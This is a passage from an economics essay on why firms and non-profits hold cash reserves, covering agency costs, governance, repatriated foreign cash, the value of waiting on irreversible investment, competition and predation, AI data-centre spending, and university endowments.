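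Three of the firms, San/Bar, Conrac and Jamesbury, made no significant acquisitions after their awards, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues had not expected this. They suggested that a company with plenty of cash attracts buyers, so managers who want to keep their jobs may do better to spend it, even wastefully. If so, the threat of a takeover would encourage the waste that Jensen thought it would cure. A larger reserve helps a firm survive in Dutta and Radner's model, but it may have made these three firms lose their independence sooner. Three cases are too few to be confident of that.

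### Cash-rich companies as buyers

*Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) found a similar pattern in a larger study of ordinary acquisitions, covering 487 deals from 1977 to 1993. Companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt acquisitions, and more likely to buy businesses unlike their own. These bidders lost seven cents of market value for each dollar of excess cash they held. Their operating performance also tended to decline after the merger.

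Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, repeated the test on 2,785 deals announced between 1985 and 2015. Overall, they found the same relationship between cash and share prices. If one buyer's cash ratio was ten percentage points higher than another's, its shares did about 0.4 points worse around the announcement. But the result changed when they separated the deals by how the buyer paid:

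| Payment | Number of deals | Average change in buyer's share price | Effect of a cash ratio 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 980 | +1.0% | −0.04 points |
| Shares | 1,229 | −2.8% | −0.61 points |
| Both | 576 | −2.1% | −0.41 points |

Only the effect for deals paid entirely in shares was statistically significant. Jensen's theory predicts the opposite pattern, because it is about managers spending cash. Lie and Liu suggest instead that when a company has plenty of cash but pays with its own shares, investors conclude that its managers think the shares are overpriced, and the price falls.

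Lie and Liu also found no evidence that high cash levels lead companies to make more acquisitions, even when they pay in cash. After the deals, operating performance improved more at buyers that had held more cash. These results seriously weaken Harford's conclusion, although the two studies measured cash differently. Harford measured it relative to what a company would normally hold, while Lie and Liu's main tests used the ordinary cash ratio. Stricter corporate governance rules, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, may also have changed how managers behave since Harford's study.

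Managers can build an empire without cash. Lie and Liu point out that the telecoms company WorldCom grew through acquisitions that it paid for with shares. If managers can buy companies this way, we may learn little about their ambitions from the company's cash balance.

### Do poorly supervised managers hold more cash?

Companies' rules affect how easily owners can remove managers. Many US companies have takeover defences, which make it harder for an outsider to buy the company against the managers' wishes. In *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008) used these defences and the share of the company that insiders own to measure how well shareholders could control managers. Companies whose shareholders had weaker control held less cash. Those with both excess cash and weak shareholder rights spent more on acquisitions and capital investment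 and were less profitable.

Harford and colleagues concluded that poorly controlled US managers spend cash quickly rather than hoard it. When these managers returned money to shareholders, they preferred buybacks to higher dividends, which investors would expect them to maintain. This preference fits Jensen's view that managers avoid committing to pay out future cash.

In a 2005 draft of their work on governance, Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith followed companies that had excess cash. Over five years, the median company used up almost 30% of the excess. Companies with many takeover defences used more than half, while those with few largely kept it. The poorly governed companies that drew down their cash earned lower returns on their assets afterwards.

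However, firms can lose cash through operating losses as well as by spending it on expansion. Opler and colleagues found that large changes in excess cash came mainly from operating losses. If poorly governed companies are also badly run, losses could explain both their shrinking reserves and their low returns. Harford and colleagues found only limited evidence that excess cash changes the relationship between governance and profitability, so weak oversight may reduce profits whether or not a company has excess cash. Companies with many takeover defences may also be older, steadier businesses that need smaller reserves.

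Studies that compare countries have tended to find the opposite, that companies hold more cash where the law protects shareholders poorly. Couzoff, Banerjee and Pawlina (2020), in *Effectiveness of Monitoring, Managerial Entrenchment, and Corporate Cash Holdings*, argue that the results conflict partly because "governance" combines owners' ability to stop managers from wasting money with their ability to replace managers. In the paper's model, these two abilities have opposite effects on cash.

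A simplified example shows why. Suppose managers waste three cents a year of every surplus dollar they keep. At a 6% discount rate, this costs the owners 50 cents per dollar in today's money. If replacing the managers would cost $30 million, the owners will tolerate a surplus of up to $60 million, because only above that amount does the waste cost more than the replacement. Other changes to the firm's governance move this limit:

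| | Waste per surplus dollar per year | Cost of replacing managers | Largest surplus the owners tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 cents | $30 million | $60 million |
| Managers easier to replace | 3 cents | $15 million | $30 million |
| Waste better controlled | 1.5 cents | $30 million | $120 million |

Better control of waste leads to a larger reserve, because each surplus dollar does less harm and owners have less reason to object. Managers build up cash to just below the level at which owners would dismiss them. In the cash model by Bolton and colleagues, this means managers set the payout boundary too high.

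This model predicts that managers who are harder to replace will hold more cash, so it cannot explain why US companies with many takeover defences hold less. Managers in the model can hoard cash but cannot spend it on building an empire, because their firm has a single project and no opportunity to grow. The American results suggest that many managers would rather spend.

**Public and private companies.** The managers of a private company often own much of it, so they have less reason to keep money that its owners want back. In *Determinants of corporate cash policy* (2013), Gao, Harford and Li found that private companies held about half as much cash as public ones, although private companies generally find it harder to raise outside money. The precautionary motive alone would lead private companies to hold more cash. Gao and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to agency costs in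 public companies.

But companies do not go public at random, and Begenau and Palazzo showed that many research companies already have a lot of cash when they list. The owners of a private company can also sometimes keep the reserve in their own bank accounts and put money in when the company needs it, in which case its accounts would understate what it can draw on. Gao and colleagues' comparison is suggestive, but it cannot fully separate the effect of better supervision from these differences.

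In *Agency Conflicts and Cash* (2014), Nikolov and Whited modelled a firm whose manager chooses how much to invest, save and pay out. They estimated the model by finding the settings that made simulated firms behave most like real ones. The manager's interests could differ from the owners' for three reasons: owning only a small part of the firm, being paid more when the firm is larger, and taking private benefits from the firm's resources.

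Nikolov and Whited found that private benefits had a large effect on how much cash the firm held, and pay based on size had a smaller one. Managers appeared to take more private benefits at firms with fewer large or institutional shareholders. Low ownership by managers was also an important factor in the long rise in corporate cash. But agency costs explained little of the large reserves at small firms, which is consistent with the evidence that those firms save because outside money is expensive.

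The estimates depend on the model's assumption that managers can take more private benefits when the firm holds more cash, which gives them a reason to hoard it. If managers keep cash for a reason the model omits, the estimates may attribute that hoarding to private benefits instead.

Together these studies suggest that poor oversight can lead a firm to hold either more or less cash than its owners want. The direction depends partly on what managers gain from size and security, and partly on what owners can do about it. The amount of cash a firm holds is therefore a poor guide to whether it is following its owners' goal.

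### What a dollar is worth under different managers

Share prices provide another test, because investors who expect managers to waste a dollar should value it at less than a dollar while it is still in the bank. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2007), in *Corporate governance and the value of cash holdings*, estimated that $1.00 of cash in a poorly governed firm was worth $0.42 to $0.88 to shareholders. Using data from 1990 to 2003, they estimated how much more a company's shares gained in a year when it added a dollar to its cash, after allowing for changes in earnings, debt and other assets, and compared companies with strong and weak governance.

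They measured governance by the number of takeover defences and, separately, by how much of the company belonged to institutions with stakes above 5%, which have enough at risk to keep an eye on managers. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020), in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, later tried to reproduce the results for the same years:

| Governance measured by | Weak, original | Strong, original | Weak, repeat | Strong, repeat |
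|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover defences | $0.42 | $1.62 | $0.88 | $1.23 |
| Large institutional shareholders | $0.88 | $1.27 | $1.22 | $1.37 |

A dollar of cash was worth more in well-governed companies in every comparison, but the differences were much smaller in the replication. When Halford and colleagues added more years of data, the difference in the comparison based on large shareholders was no longer statistically significant.

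They also argued that the higher figures are implausible. A dollar inside a firm cannot be worth more than it would cost the firm to raise another one. If raising money uses up 8% of the amount raised, a firm has to raise about $1.09 to end up with a dollar, so a dollar it already holds is worth at most $1.09. A value of $1.62 implies that the average well-governed public company loses 38% of what it raises, whereas a company selling shares to the public for the first time loses about 25%.

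Gaining a dollar and losing one should change a firm's value by about the same amount. Halford and colleagues found that the method's estimate of a dollar's value was $1.07 in years when firms added to their cash and $0.15 in years when they drew it down. This is probably because changes in cash often accompany other news. If a company's new product sells well, its cash and share price both rise, and the method may attribute some of the product's value to the cash.

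This makes the dollar values unreliable and the difference between companies harder to interpret. A rise from $0.60 to $0.70 would suggest that better governance reduces waste, but a rise from $1.20 to $1.30 would mean that the better-governed companies are shorter of money, which is not an improvement.

A second test in Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's draft compares companies' market values with the book values of their assets. By this measure, good governance roughly doubled the value of excess cash. Because the two methods agree, it is more likely that investors trust some managers with cash more than others. However, large investors choose which companies to own, and may prefer those whose managers already use money well.

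### When trapped cash came home

US tax on foreign profits led companies to keep large amounts of cash abroad for years, and changes in the law later released it. These changes affected many companies at once, so they are a larger test of what managers do with newly available money than eleven lawsuits.

In 2004 Congress gave companies a one-year tax holiday, which let them bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5% instead of up to 35%. They brought back roughly $300 billion. Congress wanted them to invest the money in the United States, and the rules barred them from spending it on dividends or share buybacks.

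Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, in *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (2011), found that the money did not increase domestic investment, employment or research. Instead, payouts to shareholders rose by 60 to 92 cents for each dollar that companies brought home. The restriction was easy to avoid because cash is flexible. A company could use the foreign dollar for an investment it had already planned and give shareholders the domestic dollar it had set aside for it.

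In this case, most managers seem to have given up the money as soon as the tax allowed it. That counts against hoarding and empire-building as general explanations for cash held abroad. But Faulkender and Petersen, in *Investment and Capital Constraints* (2012), found that companies short of money put most of what they brought home into approved domestic investment. Other companies, which accounted for most of the money, did not invest more, and there was little change in payouts. In both studies, companies with easy access to money did not need the cash for investment, but the results differ on how much of it shareholders received.

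The 2017 reform was larger and permanent. *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity* (Albertus, Glover and Levine, 2025), which uses confidential government data, reports that the reform gave companies access to at least $1.7 trillion. It found no increase in US capital spending, wages, research or acquisitions. Companies paid out about 30 cents of each freed dollar over the next two years, mostly through buybacks, and kept about 48 cents as cash. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* reviewed the evidence on the reform and found no substantial problems with the study's methods.

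The smaller payout does not necessarily mean that managers had become less generous since 2004, because the money companies chose to bring home then is not comparable with the money the 2017 law made available. During the 2004 holiday, companies had a year to choose which profits to bring home, so they probably brought back money they had a use for. The 2017 law taxed accumulated foreign profits whether or not companies moved them, and companies were then free to wait.

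Keeping almost half the money still looks odd, because a company short of cash should have invested more and one with plenty should have paid out more. Albertus and colleagues tested whether managers were keeping the money for themselves by comparing companies with more and less concentrated institutional ownership. They found no difference in payouts, retention or investment. Acquisitions did not rise either, which is evidence against empire-building. Payouts were similar when they extended the data to 2021, although by then the pandemic had also given companies a reason to save.

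The companies may have kept the money as a precaution, even if they had no trouble raising funds at the time. The law that released the cash also made it cheaper to hold, by reducing the tax that companies paid on interest relative to the tax their shareholders paid.

Companies had been investing some of the money abroad. Harford, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Foreign Cash*, found that companies with trapped cash invested too much abroad and too little at home, especially if they had serious agency problems. Albertus, Glover and Levine (2022), in *Foreign investment of US multinationals*, estimated that the 2017 reform would reduce foreign investment by 15.6% on average.

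Excess foreign investment can look like empire-building even when it serves the owners. Suppose the tax on bringing a dollar home is 20 cents today, but the company expects it to fall to 5 cents in five years. If the company pays the dollar out now, the owners receive 80 cents, which grows to $1.07 over the five years if they can earn 6% a year elsewhere. If the company instead invests the dollar in a poor foreign project that earns 3% a year, the owners receive $1.10 after tax in five years, so loyal managers would choose the poor project.

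Albertus and colleagues suggest that companies may also have kept so much cash in 2017 because the decision hardly mattered to their owners. With a carrying cost of 1% a year, an unnecessary $1 billion costs shareholders $10 million a year. For a company worth $200 billion, that is 0.005% of its value, too little to justify a campaign against the managers. Even attentive owners would not bother to object, so good oversight would have almost no effect on the amount of cash. Managers of such a company can follow their own preferences about how much to keep, without any obvious conflict, until they start spending it badly.

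## Waiting, committing and competing

Even a firm with loyal managers, enough money and a profitable project may do better to leave its cash in the bank for another year. Money spent on a specialised factory is hard to recover, and in a year the firm may know much more about whether the factory is worth building. But waiting can hurt the firm, especially if a competitor builds first.

### What a year's delay is worth

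In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) explains the value of waiting with a hypothetical widget factory. A firm can build the factory instantly for $800 but can't resell it. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

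If the firm builds now, its expected revenue is worth $1,100 in today's money, so it gains $300. Business schools usually teach that a firm should invest whenever a project is worth more than it costs, and by that rule the firm should build now. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected gain is $386. The freedom to decide later is worth the difference, $86.

The firm loses $100 of first-year revenue by waiting. But it saves about $73 by paying for the factory a year later, and about $114 by keeping the option not to build if the price falls. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642.

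Futures contracts would not change this decision. The firm could use them to remove all the risk from its widget income, but building now would still be worth only $300. Hedging protects the firm against a change in the price, but the firm must still wait to learn what the price will be.

The value of waiting explains why a firm postpones a project, but not why it keeps the $800 in the bank. The firm has a reason to hold the cash only if raising money next year might be expensive or slow.

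Uncertainty alone does not make waiting worthwhile either. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, treated holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investments as two ways of staying flexible, and related the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. A few variations on the widget factory show why. The table gives the firm's expected gain in dollars:

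| Next year's price | Build now | Wait, and learn the price before deciding | Wait, but decide without knowing the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 or $75 | 300 | 273 | 273 |
| $150 or $50 | 300 | 386 | 273 |
| $200 or $0 | 300 | 636 | 273 |

If the firm will learn nothing before it has to decide, it should build now, however uncertain the price is. It should also build now if the price can only move to $125 or $75, because the factory would be worth building at either price, so the news would not change the decision. Flexibility is valuable when the firm expects to learn something that could change its decision. A reserve held as insurance is different because it can cover a loss that came without warning.

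### Equipment that someone else would buy

Building the factory now would be less risky if the firm could resell it next year. In Pindyck's example, the resale price would have to be at least $740 for building now to be as good as waiting. But if the price of widgets falls to $50, the factory will be worth only $550 to a widget maker, so a buyer paying $740 would have to come from outside the widget business.

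Kim and Kung (2017), in *The Asset Redeployability Channel*, tested whether firms with more saleable equipment are less cautious when the future becomes harder to predict. In the 2013 draft, *Asset Redeployability, Economic Uncertainty, and Corporate Investment*, they measured saleability using US government figures on what 123 industries spent on 180 types of asset. They gave each type a score equal to the share of industries that used it. Truck trailers scored 0.65, and drilling for oil and gas scored 0.02. New plants and custom software scored zero because they are built for one user. Each industry's score was the average for the assets it bought, and these averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.68.

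They then looked at four events that caused a jump in expected stock market volatility: the Gulf War of 1990, the Russian default of 1998, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the financial crisis of 2007–09. Their data covered 91,526 quarterly records of US firms. After a typical jump, a firm whose assets were one standard deviation less saleable cut its quarterly investment by an extra 0.13% of its total assets. This effect is fairly large, since the median firm invested only 0.9% of its assets in a quarter.

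Worse prospects after these events do not seem to explain why firms with less saleable assets responded differently. The difference remained when Kim and Kung controlled for sales growth, cash flow and market value, and it did not appear when they repeated the test around arbitrary dates in the calm years of 1995 and 2005. When volatility fell again, firms with less saleable assets increased their investment by more than other firms did.

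The effect was strong in industries where firms' sales rise and fall together and close to zero in the others. We would expect this if the effect depends on resale. A firm whose sales have collapsed can still sell equipment to a competitor that is doing well, but if all its competitors are in trouble too, it needs a buyer from another industry.

However, counting the industries that use an asset can miss buyers within the same industry. Aircraft score low in the draft because few industries use them, although airlines regularly sell used planes to one another. The published version also accounts for how usable assets are within an industry. It reports that more saleable assets recover more of their value and trade more actively second-hand.

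Uncertainty also makes firms slower to get rid of assets. *Delayed Creative Destruction*, a study of the shipping industry, found that when uncertainty rose, firms ordered fewer new ships but also scrapped fewer old ones. Both decisions cost more to reverse than buying or selling a second-hand ship. A firm may therefore keep resources it has little use for because it might regret giving them up.

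### How much cash does the other side have?

In the examples so far, nobody else reacts to what the firm does. A firm with competitors also has to consider how long each of them could survive a fight.

Imagine that an established ferry company and a newcomer each earn $10 million a year on the same route. If the established company cuts its fares, both will lose $5 million a year. If the newcomer then gives up, the established company will earn $25 million a year. A fare war costs the established company $15 million a year compared with peaceful competition, and victory brings in an extra $15 million a year forever. At a 10% discount rate, the war is worth starting if it will drive the newcomer out within seven years.

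A newcomer that cannot raise outside money therefore needs $40 million, enough for eight years of losses. If the newcomer has the money and the established company knows the newcomer would fight, there will be no war and the reserve will never be spent. But if the established company could afford only two years of losses, the newcomer would be safe with $15 million.

In the cash model of Bolton, Chen and Wang, the payout boundary depends only on the firm's own circumstances, but here it also depends on how much cash a rival holds. The newcomer's owners may therefore be right to leave $40 million in the company even though its business never needs the money.

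The newcomer's investors could keep it from failing by promising to cover its losses for eight years, which would deter the established company as effectively as cash would. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explain why investors hesitate to make this promise. They want to be able to cut off funding after poor results, because the threat gives managers a reason to perform well. But the same threat gives rivals a reason to cause poor results. The best contract makes funding more dependable than it would be if investors only had to motivate managers, but less dependable than it would be if they only had to deter rivals.

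Jensen's remedy for wasteful managers, heavy borrowing and paying out spare cash, also makes it cheaper for a richer rival to force the company out of business.

Economists and judges disagree about how often firms deliberately drive out weaker rivals. *Predatory pricing strategic theory and legal policy* describes judges as extremely sceptical, based on a view of predatory pricing that most economists no longer accept. But a rival can benefit from a firm's lack of money without cutting prices, by taking opportunities that the firm can't afford.

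Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2005), in *The Influence of Product Market Dynamics on the Firm's Cash Holdings*, found that firms hold more cash and use more derivatives when their growth opportunities overlap more with those of their rivals. This holds both across industries and within them. Investors seem to agree that such firms need the money, since Chi and Su, in *Product Market Threats and the Value of Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that a dollar of cash is worth significantly more at firms facing a greater threat from rivals.

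Firms with overlapping opportunities may have other reasons to save, such as heavy spending on research. *The effect of predation risk on cash holdings* helps to separate these explanations. It found that independent US property and liability insurers held more cash in markets dominated by a few companies, while insurers that could draw on a larger group's capital did not. If those markets required every insurer to keep more cash, both kinds should have held more. The group seems to hold the reserve for its members, as a bank does for a firm with a credit line.

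### Does cash win customers?

Fresard's *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior* tested whether firms with more cash than their rivals later take business from them, using data on 105 product markets. A firm whose cash relative to its rivals' was one standard deviation higher increased its market share by 2.9% over the next two years, which would raise a 10% share to about 10.3%.

A firm may have a lot of cash because it is already winning customers, so market share could be affecting cash instead of the reverse. To address this, Fresard used the part of a firm's cash that could be predicted from how tangible its assets were. This method works only if the tangibility of a firm's assets affects its market share solely through its finances. That is debatable, because firms with few tangible assets often do more research, which could win them customers however much cash they hold.

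Cuts in import tariffs provide a better test. When a tariff falls, foreign competition suddenly increases, and domestic firms have to respond with the cash they already have. Firms with more cash did significantly better after large cuts. Adler, Ahn and Dao (2025), in *Tariffs, Corporate Cash Holdings, and Innovation*, studied large firms in the G7 countries and found no change in their cash when their own country cut its tariffs. This makes it less likely that the firms with more cash had saved it because they expected a cut.

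An earlier version of the research, in Frésard's thesis *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings* (2009), examines how the extra cash helped. It covers US manufacturers from 1973 to 2005 and estimates a smaller gain in market share, 1.8%. Cash-rich firms gained more when they spent their reserves on equipment, research and hiring. Spending on advertising or acquisitions did not explain any of the gains.

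Some of the benefit came from cash that firms did not spend. When incumbents held one standard deviation more cash, about 5% fewer competitors entered their market. Firms with cash-rich rivals also invested less than their own opportunities seemed to justify. These findings resemble the ferry example, in which a reserve makes a fight unattractive. However, competitors may also avoid cash-rich markets for reasons the study could not measure.

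Fresard found that cash had a larger effect when rivals were financially weak, and that the effect was twice as large in competitive markets as in concentrated ones. The thesis reports the opposite for market concentration, so the evidence on that point is unreliable.

Market shares add up to 100%, so the firms in an industry could not all gain share by doubling their cash. But each firm's saving gives its rivals a reason to save more, so together they may hold more than they would if they could agree on a limit. Bostrom suggested that competition with equally powerful agents might make acquiring resources less worthwhile. For reserves, competition may make it more worthwhile, although the cost of carrying cash still limits how much firms hold.

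Recent studies mostly find that firms hold more cash when they face more competition. *Foreign competition and corporate cash holdings* (Das, Ofosu-Hene and colleagues) covers 2,451 US firms from 2000 to 2020. Those in industries with more foreign competition held more cash, particularly during financial crises. *Cash holding dynamics and competition intensity* (Adamolekun, Jones and Li) covers UK listed firms from 1980 to 2017. These firms also held more cash as competition increased, and those with large reserves gained market share.

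In the UK study, firms with distinctive products gained the most from their cash, but firms with close competitors built up their reserves more when competition increased. Perhaps firms under threat save mainly to avoid losing ground, while safer firms can use their money to expand.

The G7 study by Adler and colleagues suggests that opportunity may matter more than threat in firms' decisions to save cash. Firms increased their cash before other countries cut tariffs on their exports. After the cuts, the firms that had saved spent more on research and filed more patents. The larger market had made new products more valuable, and the firms had apparently saved to develop them. The same firms did not save when their own markets opened to foreign competitors, so the two US and UK results may not apply to very large companies.

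### When it pays to spend first

A reserve helps a firm respond to its rivals, but a firm that waits may lose the opportunity to a rival. Pindyck notes that the case for waiting weakens if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or if a patent or mining lease is about to expire.

For the widget factory, waiting is worth $386 and building now is worth $300. The firm should build now if there is more than a 22% chance that a rival will build during the year and leave it with nothing. It would give up the useful information it could gain by waiting, but that information would be worthless if a rival had already taken the market.

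Rivals can force each other into this choice. Suppose two firms could each build the factory. If both wait, a coin toss next year will decide which of them may build. If both build now, they will share the revenue. The table shows each firm's expected gain in dollars, with firm A's first:

| | Firm B waits | Firm B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | 193 / 193 | 0 / 300 |
| **Firm A builds now** | 300 / 0 | −250 / −250 |

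The firms would gain the most in total, $386, if both waited. But a firm that expects the other to wait does better by building. If both expect this and build, they lose $500 between them. So a firm may commit early even though it would have preferred more time, and an industry may end up with more factories than it needs, though no firm wanted that.

Early investment can also create options. A firm that builds a small factory in a new market may find it easier to expand there later. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* contrasts this option to grow with the option to defer investment. Greater uncertainty can increase the value of both, so it does not always favour waiting.

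Cash can be valuable in a race even though the firm will soon spend it. Frésard cites a 2007 study by Schroth and Szalay that found US drug companies with large cash balances were more likely to win patent races. A company preparing for a race may therefore build up a reserve for years and then spend it quickly. Someone reading its accounts just before the race would think it was a cautious saver, but a year later they might think it had stopped worrying about the future.

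### Turning cash into computing power

Investment in artificial intelligence since 2023 has some features of such a race. In November 2025, Meta said it would invest $600 billion in US infrastructure and jobs over three years, including data centres for AI. A month later, Microsoft announced $23 billion of new AI investment, mostly in India. St. Louis Fed economists cite both as spending plans of unprecedented scale.

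The spending is large enough to show up in national statistics. According to another St. Louis Fed analysis, US private investment in information-processing equipment and software has risen from 3.9% of GDP in the third quarter of 2023 to 4.7%, passing its dot-com peak in 2000. This category is only a rough guide to AI investment, because it includes computers and software bought for any purpose and leaves out data-centre buildings.

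Companies' cash has fallen less than these plans might suggest. The St. Louis Fed measured bank deposits and money market funds as a share of the assets of US non-financial corporations. The share was a little over 4% in the 2010s, rose above 6% during the pandemic, and has recently been around 5.5%. Companies as a whole still hold more cash relative to their assets than before the pandemic, so we can't conclude that precautionary saving has ended.

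These figures cover all non-financial corporations, and the largest technology companies may have behaved differently. The figures also leave out bonds, which made up much of those companies' savings. Apple or Microsoft could sell $50 billion of the bonds it holds and spend the money on data centres without changing this measure of cash.

Whether the companies are accumulating resources or only changing their form depends on how they pay. Here are three ways to fund a hypothetical $10 billion data centre:

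| Source of the money | Effect on the firm's cash and bonds | Effect on its total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Its existing reserve | Down $10 billion | None |
| Profits it would have paid to its owners | None | Up $10 billion |
| Borrowing | None | Up $10 billion, with $10 billion more debt |

In the first case, the firm swaps a very flexible resource for a less flexible one. In the other two, it ends up controlling more than it would have without the project, although lenders have a claim on what it bought with their money. A firm's cash ratio can therefore fall either because it is only exchanging resources or because it is accumulating them rapidly.

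Companies seem to be turning to outside money to build data centres for AI. The St. Louis Fed cites a 2025 McKinsey projection that the world will need $6.7 trillion of capital spending by 2030 to keep up with demand for computing power. Its economists expect that companies' cash will not be enough to pay for further AI investment. They also cite the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who argues that the largest cloud-computing companies are moving away from paying for all their data centres themselves and increasingly combine their own capacity with leased buildings, joint ventures and partnerships with specialist developers.

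This fits the theory better than the idea that companies have lost interest in reserves. As in the model without diminishing returns, a firm that expects high returns from every extra dollar should spend its own money first and then raise more. A firm that fears losing a race would do the same, even if it expected a poor average return. The level of spending does not show which motive is stronger.

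Leases and joint ventures let a company expand without taking all of the risk. If it leases a data centre for three years and demand is lower than expected, it can leave when the lease ends, and the developer has to find another tenant. The company has kept some flexibility by paying someone else to own the specialised building. A fifteen-year lease would preserve much less flexibility, because the company would owe rent for years whether or not it needed the computers.

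Computing power is flexible in one sense, because the same processors can train a model, answer customers' questions or run a drug company's simulations, and their owner can rent them out by the hour. Spare capacity can also be a precaution against a future shortage, so a company that spends cash on more processors than it needs today may still be saving in a different form.

But computing power is much harder to store than cash, because an unused hour of processor time can't be saved for later. The equipment also loses value quickly. Pindyck gives computers as an example of assets that resell for well below their purchase price even when new, because buyers suspect defects.

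Kim and Kung rank computers and office buildings among the most saleable assets because many industries use them. An AI data centre would probably rank lower. Few law firms or retailers could use thousands of processors designed for training large models, and the building, with its power supply and cooling, has few uses except housing computers.

The likely buyers are other companies that develop or rent out AI, and these companies tend to do well or badly at the same time. A company that lost customers to a better model could probably lease its computing capacity to the company that made that model. But if overall demand for AI fell short, they would all have spare processors at once, and the price would collapse just when the sellers needed the money. Computing capacity is therefore a flexible resource while demand is strong, but a poor substitute for cash in an AI industry slump.

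## Organisations whose final goal is not profit

Almost every organisation discussed so far, from airlines to AI developers, officially exists to make money for its owners. Universities, charities, non-profit hospitals and state-owned firms offer a more direct test of instrumental convergence, because their final goals differ. A museum exists to show people art and a hospital to treat the sick. If both build reserves for the same reasons as a drug company, those reasons probably don't depend much on the goal.

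A non-profit can earn more than it spends, but it cannot legally distribute the surplus to the people who control it, so it has no shareholders to pay and no shares to sell. It can either save a spare dollar or spend it on its mission. A soup kitchen achieves its final goal directly by serving a meal today, as a firm does by paying a dividend, while a dollar in the bank only helps it provide meals later.

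Many non-profits keep their reserves in an endowment, a fund of investments that supports their work. Donors often require the organisation to preserve their gifts forever. The rest of the fund, called quasi-endowment, is money the organisation chooses to treat as permanent but could spend. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, reports that quasi-endowment made up 34% of the average US university's fund in 1985, so donors' restrictions explain only part of the saving.

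### Reserves at soup kitchens and hospitals

*The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* (Fisman and Hubbard, 2003) gives the example of a church soup kitchen in Manhattan after the stock market fell in 2000–01. More people needed meals just as donors had less to give.

A kitchen like this might receive $500,000 in a good year and need $400,000 to feed everyone who comes. In a bad year it might receive $300,000 and need $600,000, so without a reserve it would have to turn away half the people. Saving the surplus from three good years would cover the gap. Although the kitchen has no interest in profit, it has the same hedging demand as a shipping company that finds its best bargains in a slump.

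To find out whether non-profits save in this way, Fisman and Hubbard used the tax returns of 4,546 US organisations that filed every year from 1987 to 1996. They measured the endowment as net assets divided by yearly expenses, which gives the number of years the organisation could in principle run without income. The table shows typical figures for four fields:

| Field | Endowment (years of expenses) | Volatility of income | Share that had borrowed |
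|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 3.56 | 0.24 | 38% |
| Education | 2.41 | 0.14 | 67% |
| Human services | 1.38 | 0.15 | 64% |
| Health, mostly hospitals | 0.63 | 0.15 | 81% |

Across the 23 fields, those with more volatile income had larger endowments, and volatility alone accounted for 36% of the differences in endowment size. Fields where borrowing was common had smaller endowments, though this link was not significant after Fisman and Hubbard controlled for volatility and labour costs. Both results fit the precautionary motive. Education fits it less well, because its income was about as steady as hospitals' income, but its typical endowment was nearly four times as large relative to expenses.

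Twenty-three fields is a small sample, and net assets include buildings that a hospital can't spend. *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (Core, Guay and Verdi, 2006) compared 8,727 individual organisations between 1992 and 2001 and counted only cash, savings and securities. The median arts organisation held enough to cover 1.34 years of expenses, and the median health organisation 0.24. Organisations with more volatile income again held more, while large ones and those that had borrowed held less.

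The median organisation's liquid funds came to 47% of its other assets, compared with 6.5% for the median company in Opler and colleagues' data. Part of this gap comes from definitions, since an endowment includes shares and long-dated bonds that company accounts would not count as cash. But a non-profit also has fewer ways to raise money quickly and nobody to return surplus money to.

Most non-profits have no endowment. *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* (Lo, Matveyev and Zeume, 2025) analysed tax filings from 374,351 US organisations for 2008 to 2020. Only about 11% had an endowment, according to The NonProfit Times' *NPO Investing*. Those that did tended to choose investments that offset the risks in their other income, which suggests they see the fund partly as insurance. Charities without an endowment may still keep some cash in the bank, and many presumably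 never have enough to save.

### What is a university saving for?

The largest endowments belong to universities. The combined endowments of the 17 richest universities in the United States grew from about $249 billion in 2016 to $426 billion in 2025 (Sherman, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *US Endowment Study*). Hansmann asked why such funds exist, since adding to them leaves less money for today's students and research.

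Universities usually say they save because they owe it to future students. Hansmann thought this was a weak argument, because future students will probably be richer than today's. A university also invests in the future when it hires good researchers or buys books, so it should save only if shares and bonds bring a better return than those investments do.

Hansmann found precaution a more convincing reason for universities to hold endowments. A university can't sell shares, and its buildings make poor collateral because few other organisations could use them. It also can't shrink quickly, since many professors have permanent posts and students enrol for years at a time. Hansmann estimated that if Yale had lost all its federal funding in the 1980s, about a quarter of its budget, it could have replaced the money from its endowment for twenty years.

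Yale's accounts show little sign that it used the fund this way. In the 1970s its energy costs rose, government support stopped growing and its budget stayed flat after inflation. Yet from 1971 to 1980 its withdrawals, after subtracting new gifts, averaged only 2.2% of the endowment a year, compared with 3.4% in the better years of 1967 to 1970. Between 1920 and 1985 they exceeded 4.5%, Yale's estimate of its long-run return, just once. Hansmann didn't consider this conclusive, because Yale would have had to sell shares at the low prices of the 1970s.

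The accounts also show that Yale's endowment shrank relative to its budget. After inflation, the endowment grew twelvefold between 1920 and 1985 but the budget grew about thirtyfold, so the endowment fell from nearly eight years of spending to three. An organisation can therefore add to its reserve almost every year and still become more dependent on current income.

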